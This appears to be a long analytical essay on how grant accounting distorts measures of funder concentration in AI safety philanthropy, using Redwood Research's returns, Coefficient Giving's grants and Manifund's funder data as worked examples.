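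A foundation's research grant is usually a contribution. *FASB clarifies scope and accounting guidance for contributions received and contributions made*, a note by the accounting firm KSM, explains that neither a benefit to society nor progress on the funder's own mission counts as value received.

The barrier is harder to judge. According to FEI Daily's *Financial Reporting and Regulatory Update*, signs of one include a measurable performance target and a limit on the recipient's discretion over how it does the work. Before the accounting update, a recipient could ignore a condition if the chance of failing it was remote. Clark Schaefer Hackett's *Improved Guidance for Not-for-Profit Grant and Contribution Accounting* notes that this exception no longer applies to years beginning after 15 December 2018, which covers all of Redwood's returns.

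A restriction is different from a condition. If Alder gives Northgate money to spend only on workshops, Northgate records the revenue immediately, in a separate class of net assets.

Suppose Alder's March 2025 grant to Northgate had been $3.6 million over three years instead of $1.2 million over one. Northgate's other income is still $800,000 a year, and its largest other payer is the AI company with the $350,000 contract.

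| Northgate's accounting and the grant's terms | Revenue from Alder, 2025 / 2026 / 2027 | Alder's share of revenue, 2025 / 2026 / 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Accrual, no conditions | $3.6m / 0 / 0 | 82% / 0% / 0% |
| Accrual, a condition to meet each year | $1.2m / $1.2m / $1.2m | 60% / 60% / 60% |
| Cash, Alder pays yearly | $1.2m / $1.2m / $1.2m | 60% / 60% / 60% |
| Cash, Alder pays everything in 2025 | $3.6m / 0 / 0 | 82% / 0% / 0% |

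In the first and last rows, the AI company is Northgate's largest funder in 2026, with 44 percent of revenue. An analyst who used that year's figures would conclude that Northgate didn't depend on any single funder. The second row would still apply if Alder paid all $3.6 million up front but attached yearly conditions, because money received before the recipient meets the conditions is a liability, as the accounting firm GBQ explains.

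Grant agreements are rarely public, so an outsider usually can't see whether a grant had conditions. Comparing the recipient's revenue with the grants dated to the same year often gives a good indication.

### Matching Redwood's returns to its grants

Redwood uses accrual accounting, and no independent accountant audited or reviewed its 2024 accounts, according to the raw data of that year's return, which the data site Siviq reproduces. Redwood's revenue was below California's threshold for an audit, so in a year with little revenue an analyst can also lack the auditor's note on large donors.

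Most of Redwood's recorded contributions match grants that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published:

- In 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended four general support grants totaling $9,420,000. Redwood recorded contributions of $13,900,000, which leaves $4,480,000 from funders who are hard to identify.
- In August 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $10,700,000 over 18 months. Redwood recorded $11,974,000, which leaves $1,274,000. An EA Forum page from that July credits the Survival and Flourishing Fund with nearly $1.3 million, so the two grants seem to explain the whole year.
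- In 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,300,000 for general support. It also recommended $3,000,000 for Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley that was then a project of Redwood, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*. Redwood recorded $9,398,000, which leaves $1,098,000.
- For 2024, there is no published Open Philanthropy grant to match, and Redwood recorded contributions of $9,659.

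The 2022 match suggests that Redwood recorded the entire 18-month grant at once. If it had recorded only about $3 million for the five months that fell in 2022, other donors would have had to give it $9 million that year.

Some of the unexplained money may have come from the Future of Life Institute, whose *Redwood Research Group, Inc* (2023) lists a $500,000 recommendation but not the year of payment. The 2021 figure for Open Philanthropy is also slightly uncertain, because Good Ventures lists only two grants for that year, totaling $8,790,000. The other $630,000 may have come through another of the entities that pay out Open Philanthropy's grants.

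| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Open Philanthropy grants | Grants as a share of revenue | Grants as a share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.90m | $2.34m | $9.42m | 68% | 402% |
| 2022 | $12.05m | $12.76m | $10.70m | 89% | 84% |
| 2023 | $10.04m | $12.59m | $8.30m | 83% | 66% |
| 2024 | $0.02m | $2.92m | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| All four years | $36.01m | $30.61m | $28.42m | 79% | 93% |

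Over the four years, Redwood received $36.0 million and spent $30.6 million. Open Philanthropy provided 79 percent of its revenue and 81 percent of its contributions, so whether Redwood exceeds the 80 percent threshold depends on the denominator. If Open Philanthropy also gave the unidentified $4.48 million from 2021, its share of revenue was 91 percent.

The share for 2024 does not measure how much Redwood depends on its main funder. Contributions were 44 percent of revenue that year, so no donor could have supplied more than that, and at a threshold of 50 percent Redwood would count as not dependent on any funder. The return includes a Schedule B, so at least one donor probably gave $5,000 or more, which is 23 percent of revenue. All of Redwood's contributions in 2024 would have covered about 29 hours of its spending. Other ratios based on that year's revenue are just as odd, such as Siviq's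 calculation that the pay of Redwood's best-paid officer was 1,462 percent of revenue.

### Why Redwood's expenses fell

Redwood's expenses fell by $9.7 million between 2023 and 2024, and much of the fall came from moving Constellation into a separate nonprofit. Constellation had been one of Redwood's programmes, and Cause IQ lists it alongside a training course for AI researchers.

| Redwood's expenses | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
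|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organizations | $5.10m | $0.68m | −$4.42m |
| Salaries and benefits | $3.71m | $0.84m | −$2.87m |
| Everything else | $3.78m | $1.40m | −$2.38m |
| Total | $12.59m | $2.92m | −$9.67m |

Most of the grants went to Constellation. Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center* lists Constellation's 2023 contributions as $4,895,655 and describes Redwood's transfer of a $4,341,360 grant restricted to Constellation, along with other assets. GrantExec's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, which wrongly labels Redwood a private foundation, puts Redwood's larger grant that year at about $4.9 million, so the transfer probably made up all of Constellation's contributions. In 2024 Redwood transferred another $250,000 in cash and office improvements worth $429,955 to Constellation.

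The smaller transfers in 2024 account for 46 percent of the fall in expenses. Redwood also stopped paying to run the office, but its returns don't show how much it had spent on that. Constellation spent $2.8 million in 2023. If Redwood had spent a similar amount on the office before the split, the move would explain about three quarters of the fall.

The rest seems to be a real contraction. Four researchers on Redwood's list of highly paid staff left between June and November 2023, a fifth left in July 2024, and Redwood reported six employees on its 2024 return. Constellation also took over the pay of some administrators. Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc* lists Redwood's board chair and its former chief financial officer on Constellation's 2024 payroll. Both kept unpaid posts at Redwood.

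Redwood recorded the money it transferred to Constellation as revenue when its donors gave it, and Constellation recorded it again in 2023, when Redwood supplied about 82 percent of Constellation's revenue. An analyst who didn't remove the transfer from a field-wide count would count the same dollars twice and list Constellation as dependent on Redwood.

### The extra $1.1 million

Redwood's reported net assets at the end of 2024 were $1,099,065 higher than its opening balance and deficit imply. It started the year with $8,298,895 and ran a deficit of $2,900,438, which should have left $5,398,457, but its return lists $6,497,522.

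The return has a line for exactly that amount, labeled "Book/tax GAAP adjustment" (GAAP stands for generally accepted accounting principles). The label suggests a difference between Redwood's books and its tax return, but the return includes no explanation. The difference might be income left out of the return or a correction to an earlier year. It may also include some interest, since Redwood reported no investment income for 2024 although it held $5 million to $6 million in cash.

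Redwood's 2024 adjustment is about fifty times its reported revenue for that year. If the adjustment included even a modest grant, Redwood's top-funder share for 2024 would be very different. Adding all of it to the four years' combined revenue would lower Open Philanthropy's share only from 79 to 77 percent.

### Did Redwood's funding collapse?

The essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* opens with the drop from $10 million to $22,060 and concludes that an organization relying on a few large grants can lose almost all its revenue from one year to the next. It describes an organization that was still paying researchers although the contributions had not continued. The essay leaves open whether a funder had decided to stop or a grant cycle had ended.

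The accounts fit the end of a grant cycle better than the permanent loss of a funder. Redwood began 2024 with $8.3 million in net assets. Excluding transfers to Constellation, it spent $2.2 million that year, so it had more than three years of money at that pace and little need for a new grant. Open Philanthropy's support also resumed. Good Ventures lists a 2025 grant of $1.1 million to Redwood for work with outside researchers, and a far larger grant followed in 2026.

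The essay also reports that Redwood's assets dropped from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The drop took one year, from the end of 2023 to the end of 2024. Two thirds of it matched a fall in what Redwood owed, so net assets fell by $1.8 million.

Redwood and Constellation's combined revenue didn't collapse. Excluding transfers between them, it was about $11.1 million in 2023 and $11.9 million in 2024. Constellation received its own funding after the split, including $3.2 million in general support recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Constellation General Support*. The combined figure hides how money moved from research to the shared office. The 2024 total also depends on Lucido Data's figure of $12.6 million for Constellation's revenue that year, which may include multi-year grants.

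But Redwood did shrink. Its spending excluding transfers fell from $7.5 million in 2023 to $2.2 million in 2024. Four of the five researchers whose leaving dates appear in the returns left in 2023, when revenue still looked healthy. An analyst who relied on revenue would have dated the decline a year late and blamed it on a missing grant. The public record doesn't show whether Redwood chose to shrink or Open Philanthropy's decisions pushed it to.

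### Three ways to smooth the figures

The simplest remedy is to pool several years, dividing everything a funder gave by the organization's total revenue for the same period. For Redwood from 2021 to 2024, that gives 28.42 ÷ 36.01, or 79 percent. The result does not change much here with a different window. It is 86 percent for 2022 to 2024 and 83 percent for 2023 and 2024. The window should be at least as long as the longest grant.

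Schedule A's multi-year totals provide most of the denominator, but the public support percentage calculated from them is no substitute for tracing the grants. Redwood was too new in 2024 to have to report a percentage, but the amounts in its return imply 62 percent. Under the ceiling used for MIRI, no donor subject to the 2 percent limit could have given more than about $14.0 million, or 39 percent of total support. Open Philanthropy recommended $28.4 million, so at least $14.4 million of that must have reached Redwood through public charities, such as those that host donor-advised funds.

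Pooled figures are slow to reflect a change in funding. If Open Philanthropy had permanently stopped giving at the end of 2023, the four-year figure for 2024 would still be 79 percent. New organizations don't have enough years to pool, and one with a single large grant may have no meaningful share until its second grant arrives.

Spreading each grant evenly over its term gives a figure for each year. Open Philanthropy's $10.7 million grant over 18 months comes to $594,444 a month. If the term began in August 2022, $2.97 million belongs to 2022, $7.13 million to 2023 and $0.59 million to 2024.

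For the other grants, the analyst has to guess the terms. Suppose the $5.3 million grant started in February 2024. It would give Redwood $4.86 million for 2024 if it covered one year, and $2.43 million if it covered two. Open Philanthropy's share of Redwood's money for 2024 would be about 99 percent if the other donors' $1,098,000 from 2023 was for 2023, and between 73 and 83 percent if it was for 2024. The method gives a precise answer only when donors or recipients publish the terms of all the large grants.

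Dividing by expenses, as GiveWell does for its own cap, gives a steadier denominator because spending usually changes less than revenue. This doesn't help much when the grants themselves are uneven, as Redwood's 402 percent in 2021 shows. Redwood's expenses also jumped because it gave so much to Constellation. Leaving out Constellation's grant and all of Redwood's transfers raises the 2023 figure from 66 to 71 percent.

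Over the four years combined, Open Philanthropy's contributions equal 93 percent of Redwood's expenses. This is higher than its share of revenue because Redwood saved some of the money. All contributions together equal 115 percent of expenses, so these percentages can't be read as shares of a whole. Expenses are still useful for judging how long an organization could last. At its 2024 rate of spending, including transfers, Redwood's year-end net assets would cover about 2.2 years.

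For a field-wide count, pooling several years is probably the best default because it requires the least guesswork. An analyst should report the years covered next to each share and, where the grant terms are public, check the result by spreading each grant over its duration.

### The 2026 grant

Redwood's later returns are likely to show the same problem on a larger scale. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announced that its grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over the next two years, nearly twice Redwood's total revenue from 2021 to 2024. Manifund noted in November that the grant was missing from Coefficient's public database.

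If the grant is unconditional and Redwood received the commitment in 2026, Redwood would record the full amount as 2026 revenue under accrual accounting. The table assumes a grant of exactly $70 million, a two-year term beginning in September 2026, and an invented $5 million a year from all other sources.

| Method | Coefficient's share, 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue as recorded, no conditions | 93% | 0% | 0% |
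| Grant spread over its term | 70% | 88% | 82% |
| All three years pooled | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Redwood could file its 2027 return as late as November 2028. If it had no new large grant in 2027, that return would show another very large fall in revenue, possibly when Redwood had more staff than ever. Pooling would also need a new starting year. If a window of 2023 to 2026 included only the $70 million and the known 2025 grant for 2025 and 2026, Coefficient's share would be about 98 percent. Readers could learn almost nothing about 2023 from that figure.

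Epoch AI's donor list probably records large multi-year grants another way, with each year's installment listed separately. Coefficient's post describes a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch, and Epoch's list has a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient in October 2026, almost exactly a third of that. If the whole renewal is unconditional, Epoch's accrual accounts should include all $68 million for 2026, three times the amount on its website.

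## Why recipients' accounts and donors' totals disagree

Even if an analyst had every organization's accounts for the same years, the grants in them would not add up to what donors report giving. Some of the donors' money never reaches an AI safety organization, and organizations have income that no donor reports. An analyst can reconcile the two totals by starting from the donors' figure and correcting for one difference at a time.

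### The donors' total

The table at the top of Manifund's funder bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, is a good starting point. Manifund calls the figures a rough summary and often its best guesses. The last two rows below come from adding up the table's columns.

| Funder | 2025, $m | Expected 2026, $m |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
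| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (Berlin) | No figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly Long-Term Future Fund | 1 | 4 |
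| Total | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

The fall in Coefficient's share from 72 to 54 percent is mostly a forecast. Four funders (the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis) account for $650 million of the $852 million forecast in the table for all funders except Coefficient in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate based on more than $130 million of grants that it was finalizing in June, and by November it had not published a list of them. Without that $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62 percent. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down.

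In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. Six months later, Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion that year. Because its 2026 outlook changed, the 2025 column is a better basis for a reconciliation.

For a fixed list of organizations and a fixed year, the steps are:

recipients' revenue = donors' total
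− grants for work other than AI safety
+ grants missing from donors' lists
− the parts of grants that belong to other years, + the parts of older grants that belong to this one
− grants to recipients that aren't on the list
+ income from contracts, governments and investments
+ money that one listed organization grants to another, if the donors' total counts it only once.

A correction lowers Coefficient's 72 percent share if it removes money of which Coefficient supplied more than 72 percent, or adds money of which Coefficient supplied less than that. The table applies some corrections to the 2025 figures, each separately and starting from 72 percent.

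| Correction | Example for 2025 | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|
| Work outside AI safety | Leave out Coefficient's fund for catastrophic risks in general ($85.0m) | 67% |
| Missing grants | Add $26.7m that Coefficient may have committed but not listed | 73% |
| Missing funders | Add the Future of Life Institute's grants ($7.1m) | 71% |
| Recipients off the list | Leave out Schmidt Sciences and the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly support academics and individuals ($11.2m) | 74% |
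| The same, for Coefficient too | Also leave out a quarter of Coefficient's money (assumed) | 68% |
| Other income | Add $100m from contracts, governments and investments (assumed) | 61% |
| Double counting | Remove AISTOF's gifts through Manifund ($1.75m) | 72% |
| Ultimate donors | Count only money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 37–72% |

### Work outside AI safety

The bulletin is meant to include only grantmaking focused on AI safety, but Manifund got its $409 million figure for Coefficient by adding two Coefficient funds, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund ($324.3 million) and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund ($85.0 million). The second fund isn't limited to AI, so the total probably includes some money for work on other dangers.

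Leaving out the whole second fund probably excludes too much, since Coefficient classes some AI safety training as work on catastrophic risks in general. For example, Good Ventures lists the $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Coefficient's share after this correction is therefore probably between 67 and 72 percent.

Other funders' rows also include non-AI money that needs to be removed. About $29 million of SFF's $34 million for 2025 seems to have gone to AI work, with most of the rest going to biosecurity and various small causes. Macroscopic's expected $100 million for 2026 is an upper limit for all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. Correcting only Coefficient's row would make the field look less concentrated than it is.

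### Grants missing from public lists

Manifund warns that Coefficient's public database understates its AI giving. Three large grants announced in 2026 were missing from it:

- $160 million to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving to expand rigorous research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend;
- more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years;
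- $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, set up an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety.

The grants missing from the database add up to at least $240 million. The database lists $240.6 million for the Navigating Transformative AI Fund in 2026, so a full list would total at least twice as much. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone, which is more than both funds' published grants for the year to date ($286.9 million). Using those published grants for Coefficient and the bulletin's expected figures for everyone else would put Coefficient's 2026 share at 25 percent instead of 54 percent.

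The gap for 2025 is smaller but harder to interpret. Coefficient reports committing $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding that year. Manifund notes that this exceeds the $324.3 million in the database for the whole Navigating Transformative AI Fund, which also covers other AI work, so at least $26.7 million appears to be missing. But if Coefficient counts grants like BlueDot's as fieldbuilding, some of the $351 million may be in the other fund, and the bulletin's $409 million would already include that portion.

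The number of grants is better evidence that the list was incomplete. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025, worth $157 million, but the database lists only 189 for the whole fund, including other teams' grants. Unless the database combines grants or files some of the team's grants elsewhere, many are missing.

Recipients' accounts should include all this money, whether or not the donor publishes the grant. Adding the missing Coefficient grants raises Coefficient's share of the donors' total, while adding unpublished gifts from private donors lowers it. Outsiders can't add up the private gifts, and any list of funders will omit the most secretive donors. The funders that Manifund leaves out of its table are easier to add. One is the Future of Life Institute, which listed eight grants totaling $7.08 million for 2025. Another is the AI Safety Fund,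 whose administrator, the Frontier Model Forum, announced 11 grantees that received more than $5 million in total. Apollo Research was among them, so its accounts should show a funder that isn't in the table.

Published figures also change after analysts download them. The 2025 total for the catastrophic risks fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million over two weeks in September 2026, apparently because Coefficient moved grants to other dates or categories. Analysts should therefore give the download date of a donor-side total as well as the year of the grants.

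### Promised, recommended and paid

Coefficient's $351 million consists of commitments. The bulletin's figures for SFF are recommendations, and a recipient's accounts record money it has received or is owed. These are different stages of a grant, and the amount can change between them.

The gap was small for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2025. SFF recommended $34.33 million, and its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives $34.92 million as the amount expected to be distributed in association with the round. The total for the 2026 main round changed more. According to Manifund, SFF first announced $64.58 million of recommendations and later revised this to $63.13 million. It also withdrew one recommendation a few days after the announcement, although the recipient had already received an advance.

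A larger change affected a grant to BlueDot. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* (2024) announced about $4.98 million over two years. The entry copied in Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* has the same purpose and term but lists $2,468,511, with a note that the amount changed in February 2025. Coefficient's much larger grant to BlueDot came later in 2025 and may have replaced the second year of the earlier grant. If so, an analyst who added the 2024 figure to the new grant would overcount by about $2.5 million.

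Multi-year grants make a bigger difference. A copy of Coefficient's records on Longterm Wiki lists a grant to FAR.AI of $28,675,000 over three years, dated September 2025, for expanding its technical research team. A donor-side total counts the full amount in 2025, although an even split would put only $9.6 million in each year. The grant also changes the estimate of FAR.AI's top-funder share. FAR.AI announced "over $30 million" in commitments for 2025, and based on the other known Coefficient grants, 22 to 70 percent of that appeared to come from Coefficient. This grant alone equals 96 percent of $30 million, so Coefficient probably provided most of the money. The exact share is unclear because this grant and the $6.65 million for events add up to more than $35 million, so FAR.AI's total must either be well above $30 million or count only part of the multi-year grants.

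A rough calculation shows how much timing can matter for the whole field. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with about $1 billion expected in 2026. Suppose recipients spend each year's commitments evenly over that year and the next, while other funders' grants last one year.

| Coefficient's share of the listed funders' money | 2025 | 2026 |
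|---|---|---|
| Whole commitment counted in its first year | 69% | 54% |
| Commitment spread over two years | 62% | 44% |

The first figure is 69 rather than 72 percent because it uses the $351 million. A funder whose giving is growing this fast commits far more than its recipients are using. If a recipient records a whole grant as revenue at once, its accounts need the correction in later years instead.

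### Individuals, universities and companies

Much AI safety money goes to people and institutions that an analyst counting AI safety organizations would leave out. Schmidt Sciences divided its $10 million for 2025 among 27 projects, mostly at universities. The AI Safety Fund's grantees include the California Institute of Technology, whose accounts would look almost the same without the grant.

Whether removing these grants raises or lowers Coefficient's share depends on how much of its own money went to similar recipients. Removing only Schmidt Sciences and the Long-Term Future Fund raises the share, but exempts Coefficient, the largest funder, from the same rule. Coefficient also supports academics, and until September 2026 it ran a programme for individuals moving into the field. Correcting the share properly would require classifying all 232 grants in the bulletin's 2025 figure.

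Investments in companies are a stranger case. In October 2026 Coefficient announced a default policy for the equity from its investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. According to Manifund, Coefficient and Good Ventures donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, a global health charity, so that they have no financial interest in companies that AI policy could affect. According to the foundation, Coefficient plans to have made hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of these investments by the end of 2027.

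A single investment of this kind could appear in three places:

- Coefficient may count it in what it commits to AI safety.
- The company records it as new capital, which isn't revenue.
- The malaria charity records the donated shares as a contribution.

If investments make up part of Coefficient's expected $1 billion for 2026, no AI safety organization's revenue would include that part, so Coefficient's share of recipients' revenue will be lower than its share of the donors' total.

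### Income that donors don't report

The next correction adds income that does not appear in any grants database. MIRI got 58 percent of its 2024 revenue from investments, and Epoch AI does paid work for AI companies and governments. Hardly any of this income comes from Coefficient, so adding it lowers Coefficient's share.

No one has added up this income for the field, but it would have to exceed 2C − T to bring Coefficient's share below half, where C is Coefficient's money and T is the donors' total. That threshold is $252 million for 2025, which seems like a lot for a field whose best-known independent evaluator reported no fees in 2024. For 2026 it is only $148 million. Nvidia has promised British research computing capacity valued at $250 million over five years. If recipients recorded $50 million of it a year, that would cover about a third of the 2026 threshold, but much of it may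 go to universities, whose income an analyst would leave out.

Government money is sometimes mixed with donors' money. The UK government's AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million, whose other backers include AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. An organization with a grant from the project might record a single payment from the institute. A donor-side total would include only the foundations' shares, if those could be found. Manifund reports that nobody has published how much each backer gave.

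### Money that passes through an intermediary

A total can count the same money twice when a grant recipient also makes grants, as BlueDot Impact does. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million. By November 2026 BlueDot had given out $9.15 million in 1,276 grants, almost all of it in 2026. The bulletin lists Coefficient's grant under 2025 and a projected $11 million in grants from BlueDot under 2026. An analyst who checked each year separately for duplicates would miss the overlap because the two entries are in different years.

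It isn't clear how much of the $9.15 million came from Coefficient. One year's share of the three-year grant is $8.55 million, which is less than BlueDot gave away in the first ten months of 2026, and BlueDot also has staff to pay. Some of the money must have come from other sources or from another Coefficient grant, such as the one that came with the career-funding programme BlueDot took over in September.

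Most of BlueDot's grants go to individuals, so the money appears in BlueDot's revenue and expenses but in no other organization's revenue. Its 1,181 "rapid grants" averaged about $3,000, and its 95 career transition grants averaged about $59,000. If an analyst excludes money for regranting from BlueDot's revenue, the money granted to individuals is missing from the total based on recipients' accounts.

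An analyst can remove double counting in two ways, which change a donor's share in opposite directions. Suppose the Alder Foundation gives $10 million to an intermediary, the intermediary grants $4 million of it to other organizations, and unrelated funders give $16 million. The donors' lists add up to $30 million, and Alder's share is 33 percent. If the analyst deletes the intermediary's grants, Alder's share rises to 38 percent ($10 million of $26 million). If the analyst instead subtracts the $4 million from Alder's total and counts it as the intermediary's, Alder's share falls to 23 percent ($6 million of $26 million). The first method suits a study of who supplied the money, and the second suits a study of who chose the recipients.

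Other entries in the bulletin also overlap. AISTOF gave $1.75 million through its Manifund account in 2025, about 30 percent of everything donated on Manifund that year. The Long-Term Future Fund and Lightcone Commons both have rows in the table, but the fund planned to spend roughly $2.8 million on existing applicants in 2026, mostly through Lightcone Commons. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), run with Macroscopic, is a $10 million call for proposals on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI development safer. Both funders could include the $10 million in their expected totals.

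Manifund writes that overlap shouldn't substantially change the big picture, and the figures for the field as a whole support this. Removing BlueDot's row, the $2.8 million, the joint $10 million and AISTOF's $2.77 million through Manifund in 2026 would raise Coefficient's share for that year from 54 to 55 percent. The overlap matters much more to the count of dependent organizations. If a small group's only grant came from an intermediary, its accounts show that it depends on the intermediary, but tracing the money shows that it depends on the intermediary's donor.

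Even one funder's records can credit the same money to two grantmakers. In an earlier round, Lightspeed Grants, another programme financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, recommended some grants to applicants who had already received advances from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) or its affiliate. SFF credited that money to Lightspeed Grants in its total of recommendations, and to itself or the affiliate in its total of expected payments. An analyst who took one total from each programme could easily count the money twice or not at all.

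### Two funders with one donor

Of the $63.13 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in September for its 2026 main round, Tallinn provided $34.10 million and Dustin Moskovitz $29.03 million, or 46 percent. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are also the main source of Coefficient's money. In April, SFF still named Tallinn as the round's only funder, so organizations that wanted a major funder other than Coefficient had good reason to apply.

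Suppose an organization gets 45 percent of its revenue from Coefficient and 15 percent from SFF. Coefficient is its largest single funder, and its share is below the threshold for dependence. But if Moskovitz funded the same proportion of the SFF grant as of the whole round, he and Tuna would provide about 52 percent of the revenue, assuming that all the Coefficient money was theirs. Their share could range from 45 percent, if Tallinn funded the whole SFF grant, to 60 percent, if Moskovitz did.

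Moskovitz also planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Together the two sums would raise his and Tuna's share of the bulletin's 2026 total from 54 to 56 percent, still assuming that all of Coefficient's money was theirs. The effect on recipients is more important. An organization that sought new donors to rely less on Coefficient may have ended up with more of the same couple's money, although different people decided on the grant.

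The same tracing can also lower the measured concentration, because Coefficient has other donors. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. The couple's share of the bulletin's 2025 total is 72 percent if none of that $200 million went to AI safety, at most 37 percent if all of it did, and about 58 percent if AI safety had the same mix of donors as Coefficient's other causes. Coefficient could narrow this range by publishing how much of its AI money came from Good Ventures.

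### Shares from a third to over half

Published estimates of the largest funder's share of AI safety money range from about a third to over half, and the bulletin's figures for 2025 are higher. Much of the disagreement is over the total amount of AI safety funding. For 2023, rough public estimates of that total can produce both ends of the range, even when Open Philanthropy's (now Coefficient's) spending is held at about $46 million.

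| What the 2023 denominator includes | Total | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and small donors | $82m | 56% |
| The above and two grant programmes backed by AI companies | $102m | 45% |
| The above and AI companies' own safety teams | $134m | 34% |
| The above and university research paid for by other sources | $145m | 32% |

The first figure is a share of philanthropy from the field's specialist donors, while the last is closer to a share of all spending on AI safety, whoever does the work. Both are valid, but readers can't compare "a third" with "more than half" if an article leaves out the denominators.

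The third row is also the least certain. Its $32 million for companies' safety teams comes from guesses about the number of staff at four companies, multiplied by typical pay and a factor for other costs. The plausible range was $19 million to $54 million, which would put the share in the last row from 35 down to 28 percent. The university row has a small overlap, since Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of a $20 million programme run by the US National Science Foundation in 2023 and 2024.

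The first two rows are better for comparison with recipients' accounts. Independent organizations never receive the salaries that an AI company pays its own safety staff, so adding those salaries to the total lowers the largest funder's share without making any organization less dependent on that funder. The largest funder's share of donors' totals could be one third even if every independent organization got 90 percent of its money from one source.

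The numerator also matters, because Coefficient has four plausible AI totals for 2025 alone. If the other funders' $157 million stays the same, those totals give the following results.

| What counts as Coefficient's AI safety money, 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety grants | $157m | 50% |
| Navigating Transformative AI Fund, as listed | $324m | 67% |
| Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351m | 69% |
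| Both funds in the bulletin | $409m | 72% |

The 50 percent figure is the least fair of these because it compares one kind of work at Coefficient with everything the other funders support, including policy research. To calculate a share of technical research funding, an analyst has to remove the policy grants from both sides of the comparison.

### What Trace can and can't reconcile

Manifund's Trace database is an attempt to combine both kinds of record. At its launch in August 2026, *Announcing Trace* put total AI safety funding at $2.8 billion. By November the total was $3.5 billion. Both figures are sums over many years, so neither can be used as the denominator for a single year's grants.

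The sources listed by Manifund fall into four groups:

- funders' own records, such as those of Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and BlueDot;
- US tax filings, including those of the Future of Life Institute;
- disclosures by recipients;
- Manifund's estimates for funders that don't report their donations.

Each group can fill gaps in the others, but combining them creates new ways to count a grant twice. A grant may appear in Coefficient's records, a tax filing and the recipient's disclosures under different funders' names, with different dates and slightly different amounts, which makes the duplicates hard to match automatically. The code behind Trace is public, so an analyst can check how it handles these duplicates before relying on a total.

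Manifund's estimates cause a different problem. Trace shows $47 million of giving by AISTOF over all years, but only 9 percent of this is individual grants. The rest is lump sums, which Manifund marks as estimates. Including them improves the donors' total, since leaving AISTOF out would make Coefficient's share too high. But the lump sums aren't assigned to recipients, so an organization that got half its budget from AISTOF might appear in Trace with only its Coefficient grants. Coefficient would then seem to be its top funder with a 100 percent share.

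Trace is therefore likely to overstate how much recipients depend on the funders that publish the most. Suppose an organization has $2 million of revenue, including $800,000 from Coefficient and $1 million from AISTOF, but Trace records only the Coefficient grant. Coefficient's share would be 100 percent of the funding in Trace and 40 percent of the revenue in the organization's accounts. The second figure is correct, but without a donor list the analyst would still miss the larger funder.

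The bulletin and Trace both put AISTOF's 2025 giving at about $15 million, but Manifund compiles both, so the match isn't independent confirmation. For 2026, the bulletin's figure is $40 million and Trace's is $25 million. Outsiders can't determine which is better because the bulletin's figure rests on private communications.

For a recipient-side measure, it is sensible to use Trace to collect itemized grants, trace each one to its source and divide by revenue from the recipient's accounts. A donor-side total can include the estimates, with their share of the total reported beside it.

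### The same mismatch in research statistics

Government statisticians have the same problem when they measure research and development. The OECD's *Frascati Manual* (current edition 2015) contains the international rules. It distinguishes the organizations that fund research from those that perform it, and recommends building national totals from the performers' reports.

The main total is called gross domestic expenditure on R&D. Companies, universities, government laboratories and nonprofits each report where their research money came from and what they spent during the year on research they carried out themselves, which the manual calls intramural spending. If an organization pays someone else to do research, that spending is extramural, and statisticians leave it out of the national total because the other organization will report it. This prevents double counting without anyone having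 to match grants to payments.

Under this rule, BlueDot would report its courses and staff as its own work and list its grants to others separately. FAR.AI would also list separately the $12 million it received for regranting. Anyone studying who chooses recipients could still use both amounts, but neither would inflate the total.

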